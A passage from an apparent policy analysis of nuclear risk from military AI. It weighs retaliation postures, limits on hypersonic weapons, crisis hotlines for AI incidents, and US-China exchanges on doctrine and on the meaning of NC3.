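Some of the most effective steps have little to do with AI. Kimball wants states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would reduce the danger of a false alarm from any source. Su and colleagues think this is unlikely because states seem to be becoming more committed to launch on warning. AI Frontiers recommends focusing on limiting hypersonic weapons because they shorten the time to decide, but the earlier objections to that claim make such limits a less obvious priority.

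**Crisis hotlines** address misread signals. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for incidents involving AI, particularly between India and Pakistan, and cite the cyber link that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 2013. A government could use one to say that a drone had malfunctioned and that it was recalling the others. Signalling theory predicts that the recall would be more convincing than the explanation. Hotlines also work only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A call also could not have helped during the 45 seconds that Pakistan's official described.

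Of these measures, only **exchanges on doctrine** are aimed mainly at misjudged intentions and conventional attacks on nuclear forces. American and Chinese officers could tell each other which kinds of AI they find most threatening, and which attacks on satellites or radars they would treat as nuclear. One model is the 1989 agreement in which the Soviet Union and the United States promised to avoid certain dangerous military activities in peacetime, including harmful interference with each other's command networks.

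Such talks would have to begin by defining terms. Su and colleagues report that in China the term for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers mainly to software and technical systems, while the American term also covers planning and decision-making. The two governments could therefore sign the same promise of human control over NC3 and mean different things by it. The Arms Control Association says that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with either China or Russia on nuclear weapons since New START expired.
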